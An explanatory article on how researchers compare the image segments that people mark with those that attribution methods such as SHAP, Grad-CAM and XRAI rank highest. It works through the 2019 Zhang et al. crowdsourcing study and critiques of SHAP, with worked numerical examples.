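# Human-selected and model-selected features in image classification

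## How important image features are measured in people and in networks

Image classification means giving a picture one label, such as "lighthouse" or "office", from a fixed list. People do this at a glance. Neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of labelled examples, compute a score for every class on the list and output the class with the highest score. The best-known collection of training images, ImageNet, holds over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. By the late 2010s, networks classified its images about as accurately as people do.

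Even when people and networks classify images with similar accuracy, they may rely on different evidence. An important feature is a part of an image that a person or a network relies on, or is thought to rely on, to name what the image shows. Researchers mainly ask whether people and networks rely on the same parts, and whether other people who see only a few parts of a picture recognise it more easily from parts that people chose or from parts that matter to a network.

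Researchers cannot directly observe which image features people or networks rely on, so their findings depend on how they measure this. Human-selected features are the parts of an image that people marked, drew around, clicked or looked at as relevant to the class. Model-selected features are the parts that rank highest under an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. An attribution map displays these scores over the image, often as a heatmap. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) named the gap between the two selections "dissonance", and used the same word for the gap in how well each selection helps people recognise the image.

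### Pixels, segments and regions

The smallest possible feature is a single pixel. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, treat each pixel as a feature in images of handwritten digits, which measure 28 by 28 pixels and so have 784 features. This approach does not work for measuring which features people find important in photographs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, and no one can say how relevant a single one is.

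Researchers therefore group pixels. Zhang and colleagues cut each photograph into 50 superpixels, or segments, which are small patches of neighbouring, similar pixels whose borders tend to follow the edges of objects. Each segment counts as one feature. A grid of squares would be the simplest grouping, but one square can contain both an important part of the object and a lot of background.

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) is a widely used algorithm for making segments. *SuperCap* (2025) explains that it first turns every pixel into a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes the next steps. SLIC places a chosen number of cluster centres on a regular grid, S pixels apart. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, searching only a window of 2S by 2S pixels and measuring distance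 as a weighted mix of colour difference and spatial distance. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Pixels disconnected from the rest of their segment join a neighbouring segment. A parameter controls how compact the segments are.

Larger areas made of several segments are usually called regions. Any choice of unit limits what researchers can find. For example, someone who recognises a zebra by the spacing of its stripes can click on a striped segment but cannot click on the spacing itself.

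### Finding out what matters to people

The obvious way to measure which image features matter to people is to ask them. Zhang and colleagues showed crowd workers a segmented photograph with its label and had them click the segments that helped to identify the object, starting with the most helpful, which yields a ranking. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023), participants drew a polygon around the area they considered most relevant. A polygon only marks each pixel as inside or outside that area, so the researchers had to combine several people's drawings to get a graded map. The paper also describes, in its review of earlier work, a procedure that gets a graded map from one person. The participant rubs a blurred image with the mouse cursor, and the areas rubbed most become the sharpest.

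Eye tracking records where people look without asking them. A camera records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point, and software turns them into a map. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers pooled the fixations of several people, counted them at each location, smoothed the counts with a Gaussian filter and rescaled them from 0 to 1. They ignored how long each fixation lasted, whereas Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, gave longer fixations more weight. Both choices are reasonable, but they can produce different maps from the same eye movements.

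Müller and colleagues argue that asking people to order segments by relevance leads them to start with all the parts of the named object. They therefore leave out the context, meaning the parts of the image outside the object, such as the sea behind a lighthouse. Zhang and colleagues invited workers in their instructions to include contextual cues, but this may not be enough to overcome the habit. Drawing works poorly for scenes that have no central object. When asked to mark what makes a desert a desert, one person may outline all the sand and another an arbitrary patch of it.

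Gaze is also an imperfect measure of which image features matter to people. People tend to look at the centre of a picture and at faces, whether or not these matter for the label. They look where something relevant is likely to be, even if it turns out to be absent. They also grasp the gist of a scene so quickly that they may not need to move their eyes. People can also attend to something without looking directly at it. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* credits this discovery to Hermann von Helmholtz, who kept his gaze on a pinhole in a darkened room and found that he could still attend to a region elsewhere. Gaze is still informative, however. In the experiments of *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, people described a scene less accurately when they had not fixated the object critical to understanding it. A follow-up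 that controlled where they looked showed that fixating the object caused the difference in accuracy.

The larger problem with clicking, ranking and drawing is that people may use information they do not report. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their own workers had used context more than they acknowledged, and called for further experiments. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes that familiarity makes people like things more, yet they typically do not mention it as an influence. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, researchers used a brain-computer interface to decode which of two objects a participant had attended to, then gave misleading feedback on a quarter of the trials. Some participants went along with the feedback and reported the wrong object. However, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found that people choosing between homes or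 films were substantially accurate about what had driven their choices, and more accurate than outside observers. These experiments did not involve naming pictures, so they make it plausible that people use context without reporting it, but do not establish that they did so for any particular image.

The Bubbles method measures which features matter without asking observers to report them. It covers the image with an opaque mask that has a number of small round openings, in different places on each trial. Observers can name the object only if the parts that identify it are visible, so their right and wrong answers over many trials can be combined into a map of which parts mattered. The method requires so little of the observer that it works on rats, as in *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*. With human observers distinguishing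 between cars, *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* found regions whose visibility led to correct answers and others whose visibility led to wrong ones, which few people would mention when asked what helps them.

The procedure also affects how much people and networks seem to differ. Müller and colleagues collected three types of map from the same 25 participants for 60 photographs: their spontaneous gaze while they categorised the scene, their gaze when told to look at the relevant areas, and their drawings. They compared all three with maps from Grad-CAM, an attribution method described below. For lighthouses and windmills, the drawings were the most similar to the network's map. For offices and dining rooms, spontaneous gaze was the least similar. For deserts and wheat fields, similarity was equally low under all three procedures.

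### SHAP values and a worked example

Researchers cannot ask a network which features it used, but they can run it as often as they like. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) sorts current attribution methods into three families. Propagation methods trace signals such as gradients back through the network to the input. Perturbation methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Methods in the third and least explored family train a separate network to produce attribution maps in one pass.

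SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the network's score. A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which one could add the features:

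$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all segments, S is any set of segments that leaves out segment i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. v(S) is the network's score when only the segments in S are visible. The term in square brackets is how much the score changes when segment i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the segments in which exactly those in S come before i.

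Take a photograph of a person in a robe, loosely modelled on a kimono picture in the 2019 study, with just three segments: robe (R), face (F) and wall (W). With nothing visible the network's score for the garment is 0.1. With only the robe it is 0.5, with only the face 0.2, and with robe and face together 0.9. The wall adds nothing to any set. Three segments have six possible orders:

| Order of adding | R adds | F adds | W adds |
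|---|---|---|---|
| R, F, W | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| R, W, F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| W, R, F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| F, R, W | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| F, W, R | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| W, F, R | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |

Adding the robe before the face raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, and adding it after the face raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9. These increases of 0.4 and 0.7 average 0.55, which is the robe's Shapley value. The three Shapley values sum to 0.8, the full score of 0.9 minus the starting score of 0.1. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores that always sum this way, give absent features zero, and never fall when a feature's contribution grows.

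The face receives almost a third of the total although it adds little by itself, because it mainly raises the score when the robe is also visible. The SHAP value does not show this. Another network that scored 0.1 with neither segment visible, 0.35 with only the face, 0.65 with only the robe and 0.9 with both would produce exactly the same SHAP values without any interaction between the segments. A ranking by SHAP value therefore does not show how well a segment works by itself.

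Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of segments grows, because each subset needs its own run of the network. Three segments have 8 subsets, while 50 have about 1.1 quadrillion. Kernel SHAP, one of the shortcuts in Lundberg and Lee's paper, runs the network on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression with one on/off variable per segment. The weights favour subsets that keep very few segments or nearly all of them, and with the right weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. Deep SHAP is faster and specific to deep networks. It passes differences between the input and a reference input backwards through the layers, treating each non-linear step as if it were linear. Both methods are approximations, so two programs can give different SHAP values for the same photograph.

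### What it means to hide a segment

The formula requires the network's score with some segments missing, but the network needs a complete image, so the software fills those segments with other pixels. Black is a common filler, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that black pixels are themselves features. Filling with the average of all ImageNet pictures gives a uniform grey, which is not a typical photograph either. Medical scans sometimes allow a more natural filler. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers replaced hidden parts of a CT scan with the value for air, though they conceded that even this may produce artificial-looking inputs.

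The filler can affect the result more than the loss of the features it covers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and fed them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", classes that resemble the pattern of black squares. They then ran LIME, a relative of SHAP that also switches segments on and off, with eight different filler colours. The top-ranked features agreed between colours hardly more than random selections would have.

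Vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, allow a cleaner solution because researchers can leave patches out of the input entirely. Jain and colleagues found that this removed most of the distortion. Training a convolutional network on partly masked images also helped. But transformers avoid the distortion only if researchers drop the patches rather than black them out. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant patches, the label changes to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. They obtained better SHAP and LIME rankings by fitting a simple linear correction to the network's outputs.

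In the robe example, a darker filler might lower the score for the face alone from 0.2 to 0.05 and leave the other scores unchanged. The robe's SHAP value would then rise from 0.55 to 0.625 and the face's would fall from 0.25 to 0.175, even though the photograph and the network had not changed.

### Grad-CAM and XRAI

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) estimates which parts of an image support a class without hiding any of them. It uses the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. For each map, Grad-CAM computes how strongly the class score would change if the value at each position changed, and uses the average over all positions as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class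 remains. In the original paper's networks, the result measured 14 by 14 cells. Stretched over a full photograph, it looks like a blurry blob that covers roughly the right place.

XRAI, introduced by Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues in *XRAI* (2019), produces regions with clear outlines. It starts from an older method, Integrated Gradients, which gradually blends a blank image into the real one and adds up each pixel's influence on the score along the way to get its attribution. A black blank image assigns no attribution to black pixels, even when they belong to the pictured object, such as a black beetle, so XRAI uses both a black and a white one. It also segments the image at six levels of coarseness, so that the result doesn't depend on a single segmentation. It then builds up a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the most attribution per unit of area, and ranks the segments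 in the order they were added. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) notes that XRAI's regions can leave out important details and that its raw values are not comparable between images.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network used, or by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people expect or find sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already knew how the network worked would not need the map. They wrote about language software, but the warning applies equally to images. When people rate maps, or when researchers compare maps with human markings, they measure plausibility.

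Tests of faithfulness therefore measure how the network itself responds to changes in the image. In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels in order of their attribution and measure how fast the class score drops. In an insertion test, they add the pixels to a blank image in the same order and measure how fast the score rises. A useful control in *AnswerMap* (2026) is to delete a random region of the same size, which should lower the score much less. Both tests need a filler for the missing pixels, which causes problems, and researchers still disagree about which comparison images to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a map can be tested for faithfulness only if it comes with a definite claim about the network to test it against.

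*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found that more plausible attribution maps were not reliably more faithful. The researchers pasted small pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added cues that gave away the class, such as a coloured square in the corner. They then trained networks with an extra penalty that pushed the attribution maps towards the outline of the clothes. The penalty made the maps more plausible, by up to 14 percentage points on average on the researchers' measure. But when the cues no longer matched the classes, it improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, which suggests that the networks still relied on the cues. Training on images with everything but the clothes removed improved this accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

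### Three readings of a gap, and the reveal test

Comparisons of human maps with attribution maps usually find low to medium similarity. For example, in a photograph of a lighthouse on a coast, people might mark the tower while the attribution map highlights the sea. Müller, Thoß and colleagues point out that such a gap can mean at least three things.

- **The network uses odd parts.** It has learned that lighthouses come with sea, and its score depends on the water.
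- **The method misreports the network.** The score depends on the tower, and the attribution method has put the credit in the wrong place, perhaps because of the filler.
- **People misjudge what matters.** The sea helps people to recognise a lighthouse as well, but they marked only the object they had a name for.

A similarity score is the same in all three cases. Jaccard similarity, a common measure, divides the area that two selections share by the area they cover together. The tower and the sea do not overlap, so the score is zero regardless of what the network did or what the people needed. More refined measures that account for rank or distance cannot distinguish the cases either, because they too compare only the two selections. Any combination of the three readings can also be true at once.

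A reveal test checks whether people who have not seen an image can recognise it from the selected parts alone. Zhang and colleagues uncovered segments one at a time, in the order ranked by either people or a network's SHAP values, and counted how many a new viewer needed to recognise the image. Müller, Thoß and colleagues instead left a fixed 5% of the image visible. If new viewers recognise a lighthouse sooner from pieces of tower and sea than from pieces of tower alone, the people who marked only the tower left out something useful.

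Müller, Thoß and colleagues also gave the same fragments to the network, which helps distinguish between the other two readings. If the lighthouse score stays high with the sea alone but not with the tower alone, the network probably depends on the water. If the reverse happens, the attribution map was wrong. The inference is weaker than it looks because a picture that is 95% black is far from anything in the network's training data, and the blackness may determine its answer, as it did with the crossword puzzles.

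Success among human viewers is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the network reached those answers. Similarly, people may recognise a lighthouse at once from the segments that an attribution method ranked highest, even if the network hardly used those segments.

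## The 2019 crowdsourcing study: do people and networks pick the same segments

Zhang and colleagues took 300 photographs from ImageNet, six from each of 50 classes. Three researchers at their university chose the classes from the list of names, without seeing the pictures. Each class had to be familiar to all three researchers, have a name with a single clear meaning (which ruled out "crane"), and not be a subtype of another class, as "Persian cat" is of "cat". All three networks in the study classified all 300 photographs correctly, so the results do not show which segments lead to a network's mistakes.

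The study's three networks were strong for their time. VGG19, from 2014, is a plain stack of 19 layers with about 144 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Inception-V3 has only 24 million and replaces large filters with several small ones. Inception-ResNet-V2 has 56 million and combines Inception's building blocks with residual connections, shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. Zhang and colleagues call the networks VGG, Inception and ResNet, so their "ResNet" is Inception-ResNet-V2, not the ResNet-50 of the masking experiments described earlier.

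Sixty-eight crowd workers from 17 countries selected segments by clicking, as described earlier. Five of them worked on each photograph. On average they marked about 18 of the 50 segments in easy photographs and 17 in difficult ones. "Easy" and "difficult" refer to how hard other workers later found it to recognise the object.

The researchers admitted only the platform's most reliable workers and mixed in test questions with answers prepared in advance. Both practices are common in crowdsourcing, but they may have made the workers look more alike than they were. Because a test question about which segments matter needs a right answer, people with a different idea of a useful segment may have failed it or learned to adapt.

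### Comparing and merging the workers' rankings

Workers clicked different segments and different numbers of them, while ordinary rank correlations need two complete lists of the same items. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement between workers with rank-biased overlap (RBO). It compares the first item of two lists, then the first two, then the first three and so on, each time taking the share of items that the lists have in common. It then averages these shares, with more weight on the top of the lists:

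$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

A_d and B_d are the first d items of each list. The persistence p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight decreases down the list. Scores range from 0 for lists with no items in common to 1 for identical lists.

The average RBO between pairs of workers was 0.7, which the researchers considered high. The figure is hard to interpret because they did not report the persistence, p. If p was 0.9, two random orderings of all 50 segments would score about 0.2, and two workers who clicked the same 18 segments in unrelated orders would score about 0.47. A score of 0.7 would then mean that workers agreed to some extent on the order as well as on the object. The researchers did not report RBO between people and networks, so their figures do not show whether a network differs from people more than people differ from each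 other.

The study merged the five rankings of each photograph with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of draws. Each segment has a positive weight, and its chance of being drawn next is its weight divided by the total weight of the segments that remain. If a robe, a face and a wall have weights of 6, 3 and 1, the robe comes first with probability 0.6. If it does, the face comes second with probability 0.75, so the full order robe, face, wall has probability 0.45. The model is fitted by finding the weights that make the workers' actual rankings most probable. The merged ranking lists segments from highest weight to lowest, then the segments nobody clicked, in random order.

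### How close the networks came

For each network, the researchers sorted the segments by SHAP value, from highest to lowest, and compared the result with the merged human ranking in three ways.

- **Precision at 5** is the share of a network's five top-ranked segments that people also marked. Suppose the top five for a network are robe, sleeve, face, hand and wall, and people marked the robe, sleeve and hand but not the face or wall. Three of five match, so precision at 5 is 0.6.
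- **Kendall's tau** looks at every pair of segments and subtracts the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated rankings. The weighted version counts pairs near the top more heavily.
- **Earth mover's distance** treats the importance scores as piles of earth spread over the photograph. It is the least work, in amount times distance, needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Lower is closer, and highlighting a neighbouring segment costs less than highlighting a distant one.

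The results, with the figure for easy photographs before the one for difficult photographs, were:

| Measure | Inception | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.43 / 0.44 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| Earth mover's distance | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.6 / 1.9 | 2.2 / 2.3 |
| Weighted tau | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
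| ImageNet accuracy (%), all images | 80 | 79 | 72 |

In easy photographs, people also marked more than four of the top five segments for Inception and ResNet, but only about two of the top five for VGG. The match was lower in difficult photographs for Inception and ResNet, but almost unchanged for VGG.

Zhang and colleagues did not give a chance level for precision or define how they counted it. They wrote that precision treats the human selection as a set, so a network's segment probably counts as a match if it is anywhere among the segments that people marked. If people marked 18 of 50 segments, a random segment would match with probability 0.36, and VGG's precision of 0.43 is only slightly better. Even that lead is uncertain, because 18 may be the average for a single worker. Five workers together would have marked more, and with 22 marked segments the chance level would be 0.44.

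If a match instead required a segment to be in people's own top five, chance would be 0.10 and VGG would be far above it. But Inception's 0.89 would then mean that its top five were nearly identical to people's, which fits poorly with a tau of 0.31. VGG's tau does not depend on how precision was counted, and it is practically zero. (The researchers called it negative in their text, but their table shows 0.01 and 0.00.)

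The tau values for Inception and ResNet look low next to their precision, and the randomly ordered tail of the human ranking may be part of the reason. If people left 32 segments unmarked, about 40% of all pairs consist of two unmarked segments, whose order is arbitrary. If the researchers included these segments, a network that matched people on every other pair would still score only about 0.6 on the unweighted measure. The weighting reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

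Random selection is also a weak baseline. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so ranking segments from the centre outward would probably do better than 0.36. The researchers did not test this, so some of the agreement between people and the two better-matching networks may come only from where objects usually are.

### Do networks closer to people generalise better?

In the table, the networks rank in the same order for accuracy as for closeness to people. Zhang and colleagues concluded that networks closer to human selection tend to generalise better to new images. They noted that earlier researchers had argued the same.

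Three networks are very little evidence that closeness to human selections goes with accuracy. Three items can come in six orders, so two unrelated rankings of them would match completely one time in six. The networks differed significantly on every measure of closeness (p < .001), but those tests don't show that closeness goes with accuracy. The sample size for that question is three, however many photographs each network classifies.

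The match between accuracy and similarity to people also depends on which accuracy figures one uses. Where the researchers introduce the networks, they give 78.8% for Inception, 82.2% for ResNet and 74.5% for VGG. These figures put ResNet ahead of Inception, although Inception was slightly closer to people. The two rankings then agree only in putting VGG last. VGG was also the oldest of the three and had six times as many parameters as Inception, while Inception and ResNet share much of their design. Any of these differences could explain both VGG's lower accuracy and its lower similarity to people. A later comparison of 84 networks found the opposite trend, with more accurate networks being less similar to people.

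### How much of the gap could come from SHAP

A low match can mean that a network uses different parts of the image from people, or that the SHAP scores don't accurately show which parts the network uses. Zhang and colleagues named neither the SHAP variant they used nor the filler for hidden segments, so it is hard to tell how well SHAP worked here. They describe differences in activation passing through the network, which fits Deep SHAP, but scores for whole segments are more typical of Kernel SHAP.

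If the study used Kernel SHAP, sampling error may have been large. According to the SHAP documentation, the automatic setting runs the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features. For 50 segments, that is 2,148 runs, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. More runs make the estimates less variable.

The software can also make a network seem to use fewer segments than it does. Zhang and colleagues reported that SHAP scored nearly all segments for VGG but fewer for Inception and ResNet, and they suggested that smaller networks focus on fewer segments. But for many years, Kernel SHAP's default settings included a statistical selection step that dropped weaker features when the runs covered less than 20% of the possible subsets, which is always the case with 50 segments. Some segments may have had no score because the software dropped them. Since version 0.47, the default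 keeps only ten features, so anyone repeating the study today would need to change that setting.

#### Hidden segments

The distortion from blacked-out patches, described earlier, also affects segments. Jain and colleagues repeated their test on photographs divided into more than 130 SLIC segments, and hiding segments again strongly affected the ResNet. In one of their examples, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, ResNet-50 gives a wrong class whether the most important, the least important or random parts are missing. If removing any part has this effect, the change in score reveals little about the part removed. However, the distortion was weaker for very large patches, and the segments in the 2019 study were fairly large, with only 50 per photograph.

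A more realistic filler creates another problem, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Replacing hidden features without regard to the visible ones produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. But if the hidden features are filled with values that are likely given the visible ones, a feature that the network ignores can receive credit because it helps to predict one that the network uses. Suppose a network responds only to lighthouse towers. With the tower hidden and the sea visible, a realistic filler would often paint in a tower, and the score would rise. The sea would get a positive SHAP value although the network doesn't use it.

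#### Segments that duplicate each other

Kumar and colleagues also showed that adding a copy of a feature changes the Shapley values of the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. This matters for photographs because neighbouring segments of the same object often contain similar information.

In the earlier example, the robe had a SHAP value of 0.55 and the face had 0.25. Now suppose the software cuts the robe into two segments, and either half alone raises the score as much as the whole robe did. The face comes first in a third of all orders, where it adds 0.1. In the other two thirds it follows at least one half of the robe and adds 0.4, so its SHAP value is 0.30. Each half of the robe gets 0.25. The face now ranks above both halves, although the photograph and the network are unchanged.

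In the study's kimono photograph, people's top segments covered the garment, while the networks' top segments also included faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks gave more weight to context than people did. They may be right, but splitting a large garment into many similar segments would also lower each segment's rank, even if the network relied on the garment most.

One proposed remedy is to use asymmetric Shapley values, which, as *Beyond Shapley* (2026) explains, give some orders more weight than others in the average. For example, if one feature causes another, the cause can always come first. In the example with an undivided robe, using only orders in which the robe precedes the face gives each of them 0.4, while using only orders in which the face precedes the robe gives the robe 0.7 and the face 0.1. Choosing the weights requires prior knowledge, which Kumar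 and colleagues regard as a significant limitation. In a photograph, there is rarely a clear reason to put one segment before another.

Even when features are independent, Shapley values can hide differences between them. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies its inputs, each of which averages zero. The expected output is zero until every input is known, so all inputs get equal credit, even if one is much larger than the rest. Likewise, if a network recognised an object only when several segments were visible together, SHAP would give each of those segments the same value.

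#### Important features with a score of zero

A more fundamental objection is that SHAP can give zero credit to the feature that determines the answer. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has two on/off inputs, a and b. The output is 1 whenever a is on. When a is off, the output is 1.5 if b is on and -0.5 if b is off.

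Suppose inputs a and b are both on. The output is 1, and a alone guarantees it. SHAP scores a set of known inputs by the average output over all values of the unknown ones. That average is 0.75 with neither known, 1 with only a known, 1.25 with only b known, and 1 with both known. Adding a to the known inputs raises the average by 0.25 if a comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if a comes second, so a's SHAP value is 0. The SHAP value of b is 0.25, even though b has no effect while a is on.

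In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) measured how often such reversals occur. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the classifier's output regardless of the other features' values. In seven small classifiers of tabular data, an irrelevant feature had a larger SHAP value than a relevant one for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested. Huang and Marques-Silva compared absolute values, whereas Zhang and colleagues ranked negative values lowest, so not all of these reversals would have affected the 2019 results.

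In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics keep Shapley's way of dividing the credit and attribute the failures entirely to the rule that scores each set of features. They propose a new rule that gives a set 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise. In the example above, a would then get 1 and b would get 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) implements this rule in software.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with ordinary SHAP values for a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. On 20 images, the RBO of the top five pixels averaged 0.0 and never exceeded 0.06. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because an image of 784 pixels contains many near-duplicates, and two methods could highlight the same stroke without sharing any of their top five pixels. On ten tabular datasets, the average ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so the two kinds of score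 sometimes agreed well.

Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work that defends SHAP by crediting it with contributing to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and by noting that Lundberg and Lee's paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Huang and Marques-Silva answer the complaint that their classifiers are small by arguing that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. They also respond to the suggestion that SHAP values and relevance simply measure different things, arguing that a score of zero for a decisive feature misleads people on any ordinary understanding of importance.

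The suggestion that the two measure different things is stronger for photographs than for the critics' small classifiers. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can alter a network's answer, so hardly any set of segments would guarantee the label no matter how the rest of the image was filled in. A segment can still make the label much more likely, which is closer to what the workers in the 2019 study had to judge. For complex networks, the critics' software checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs.

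#### Noise or context

Kumar and colleagues' argument about duplicate features is the criticism most relevant to the 2019 comparison, because such features could move context up any network's ranking. But SHAP cannot have produced just noise for Inception and ResNet, or their precision would have been near chance too. Random errors in their SHAP values would usually have lowered their match with people, so the real agreement may be higher than the table shows.

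VGG's result is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues took its large earth mover's distance as a sign that it favours context. But a network that consistently favoured the background should have fewer matches than a random selection, and a negative tau. VGG's precision was at or slightly above chance and its tau was zero. Noisy SHAP values would produce these averages, but VGG could also have got them by relying on the object in some photographs and the background in others.

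Running SHAP several times on the same photographs, with new samples and different fillers, would help distinguish these explanations. If VGG's rankings changed from run to run as much as they differed from people's, its low scores would be weak evidence about the network. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a check.

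## The 2019 crowdsourcing study: whose segments help people recognise the object

In the reveal test, the second task of their study, Zhang and colleagues had new workers identify the same 300 photographs. The software uncovered the segments in one of four orders. The human order was the merged ranking of the workers from the first task, and the other three were the SHAP rankings of Inception, ResNet and VGG.

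### The guessing game

The 309 workers came from 41 countries. None had taken part in the first task, and each saw only one of the four orders. Five workers tried each photograph in each order, for a total of 6,000 trials, about 19 per worker.

Each trial began with one visible segment. The worker could type up to three guesses or press a button to uncover another segment and get up to three more guesses. Once 25 of the 50 segments were visible, the software showed the whole photograph and allowed three last guesses. It accepted synonyms and answers with one wrong letter. Of the five workers who saw a photograph's segments in the same order, the one who named the object from the fewest segments earned a 3-cent bonus. The paper mentions no penalty for wrong guesses, so workers had an incentive to guess early.

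Workers did not see the list of possible classes. In a pilot study, workers had tended to repeat labels from earlier photographs, so in the main study no worker saw two photographs of the same class.

At the end of a trial, workers who had failed to identify the object said whether it was in the picture. All workers then rated how hard the object had been to identify, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The first question could have separated people who did not see the object from people who saw it but could not think of its name, which matters for classes such as "coil" and "custard apple". Zhang and colleagues did not report the answers.

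The researchers used the ratings to classify photographs as easy or difficult. For each photograph, they took the median rating under each order and then the lowest of these medians, so a photograph was easy if at least one order made it easy. However, their worked example uses numbers of segments instead of ratings. Five workers need 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11 segments under one network's order, for a median of 6. The medians for the other two networks are 10 and 21, so the difficulty is 6. The paper does not give the cut-off between easy and difficult. Whether the labels were based on ratings or segment counts, they come from the same trials as the results, so it is not surprising that workers needed more segments for difficult photographs.

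### Early recognition and total recognition

Where a cell has two figures, the first is for easy photographs and the second for difficult ones.

| | ResNet | Human | Inception | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs recognised within 5 segments | 62 | 33 | 21 | 16 |
| Mean segments needed | 8.7 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 14.6 | 10.7 / 15.5 | 13.1 / 15.8 |
| Median segments needed | 8.0 / 15.0 | 8.6 / 13.9 | 10.2 / 15.4 | 12.5 / 15.0 |
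| Mean time in seconds | 82 / 111 | 120 / 176 | 86 / 124 | 91 / 113 |
| Photographs recognised, by difficulty | 179 / 43 | 172 / 45 | 183 / 53 | 186 / 58 |
| Photographs recognised in all, of 300 | 222 | 217 | 236 | 244 |

Only ResNet's order was faster than the human order. Within five segments, workers recognised almost twice as many photographs with ResNet's order as with the human order, a statistically significant difference. The human order did better than Inception's and VGG's. ResNet's lead shrank as more segments appeared. Over all recognised easy photographs, its order saved workers less than one segment on average. On difficult photographs, the mean number of segments needed was almost the same for both orders, and the median was lower for the human order.

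The ranking changes if one counts the photographs that workers eventually recognised. All three networks' orders did better than the human order, and VGG's, the slowest, did best. Workers recognised only five more of the 300 photographs with ResNet's order than with the human order, which could easily be chance, but 27 more with VGG's. The researchers counted a class as covered if workers recognised at least five of its six photographs. VGG's order covered 68% of the classes, ResNet's and Inception's 60% each, and the human order 58%.

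The totals are harder to interpret than the early results because the paper does not state how many of the five workers had to name a photograph for it to count, or whether guesses after the full reveal counted. If those guesses counted, part of the difference in totals would come from differences between the workers, not the segments, because everyone saw the same complete photograph at the end.

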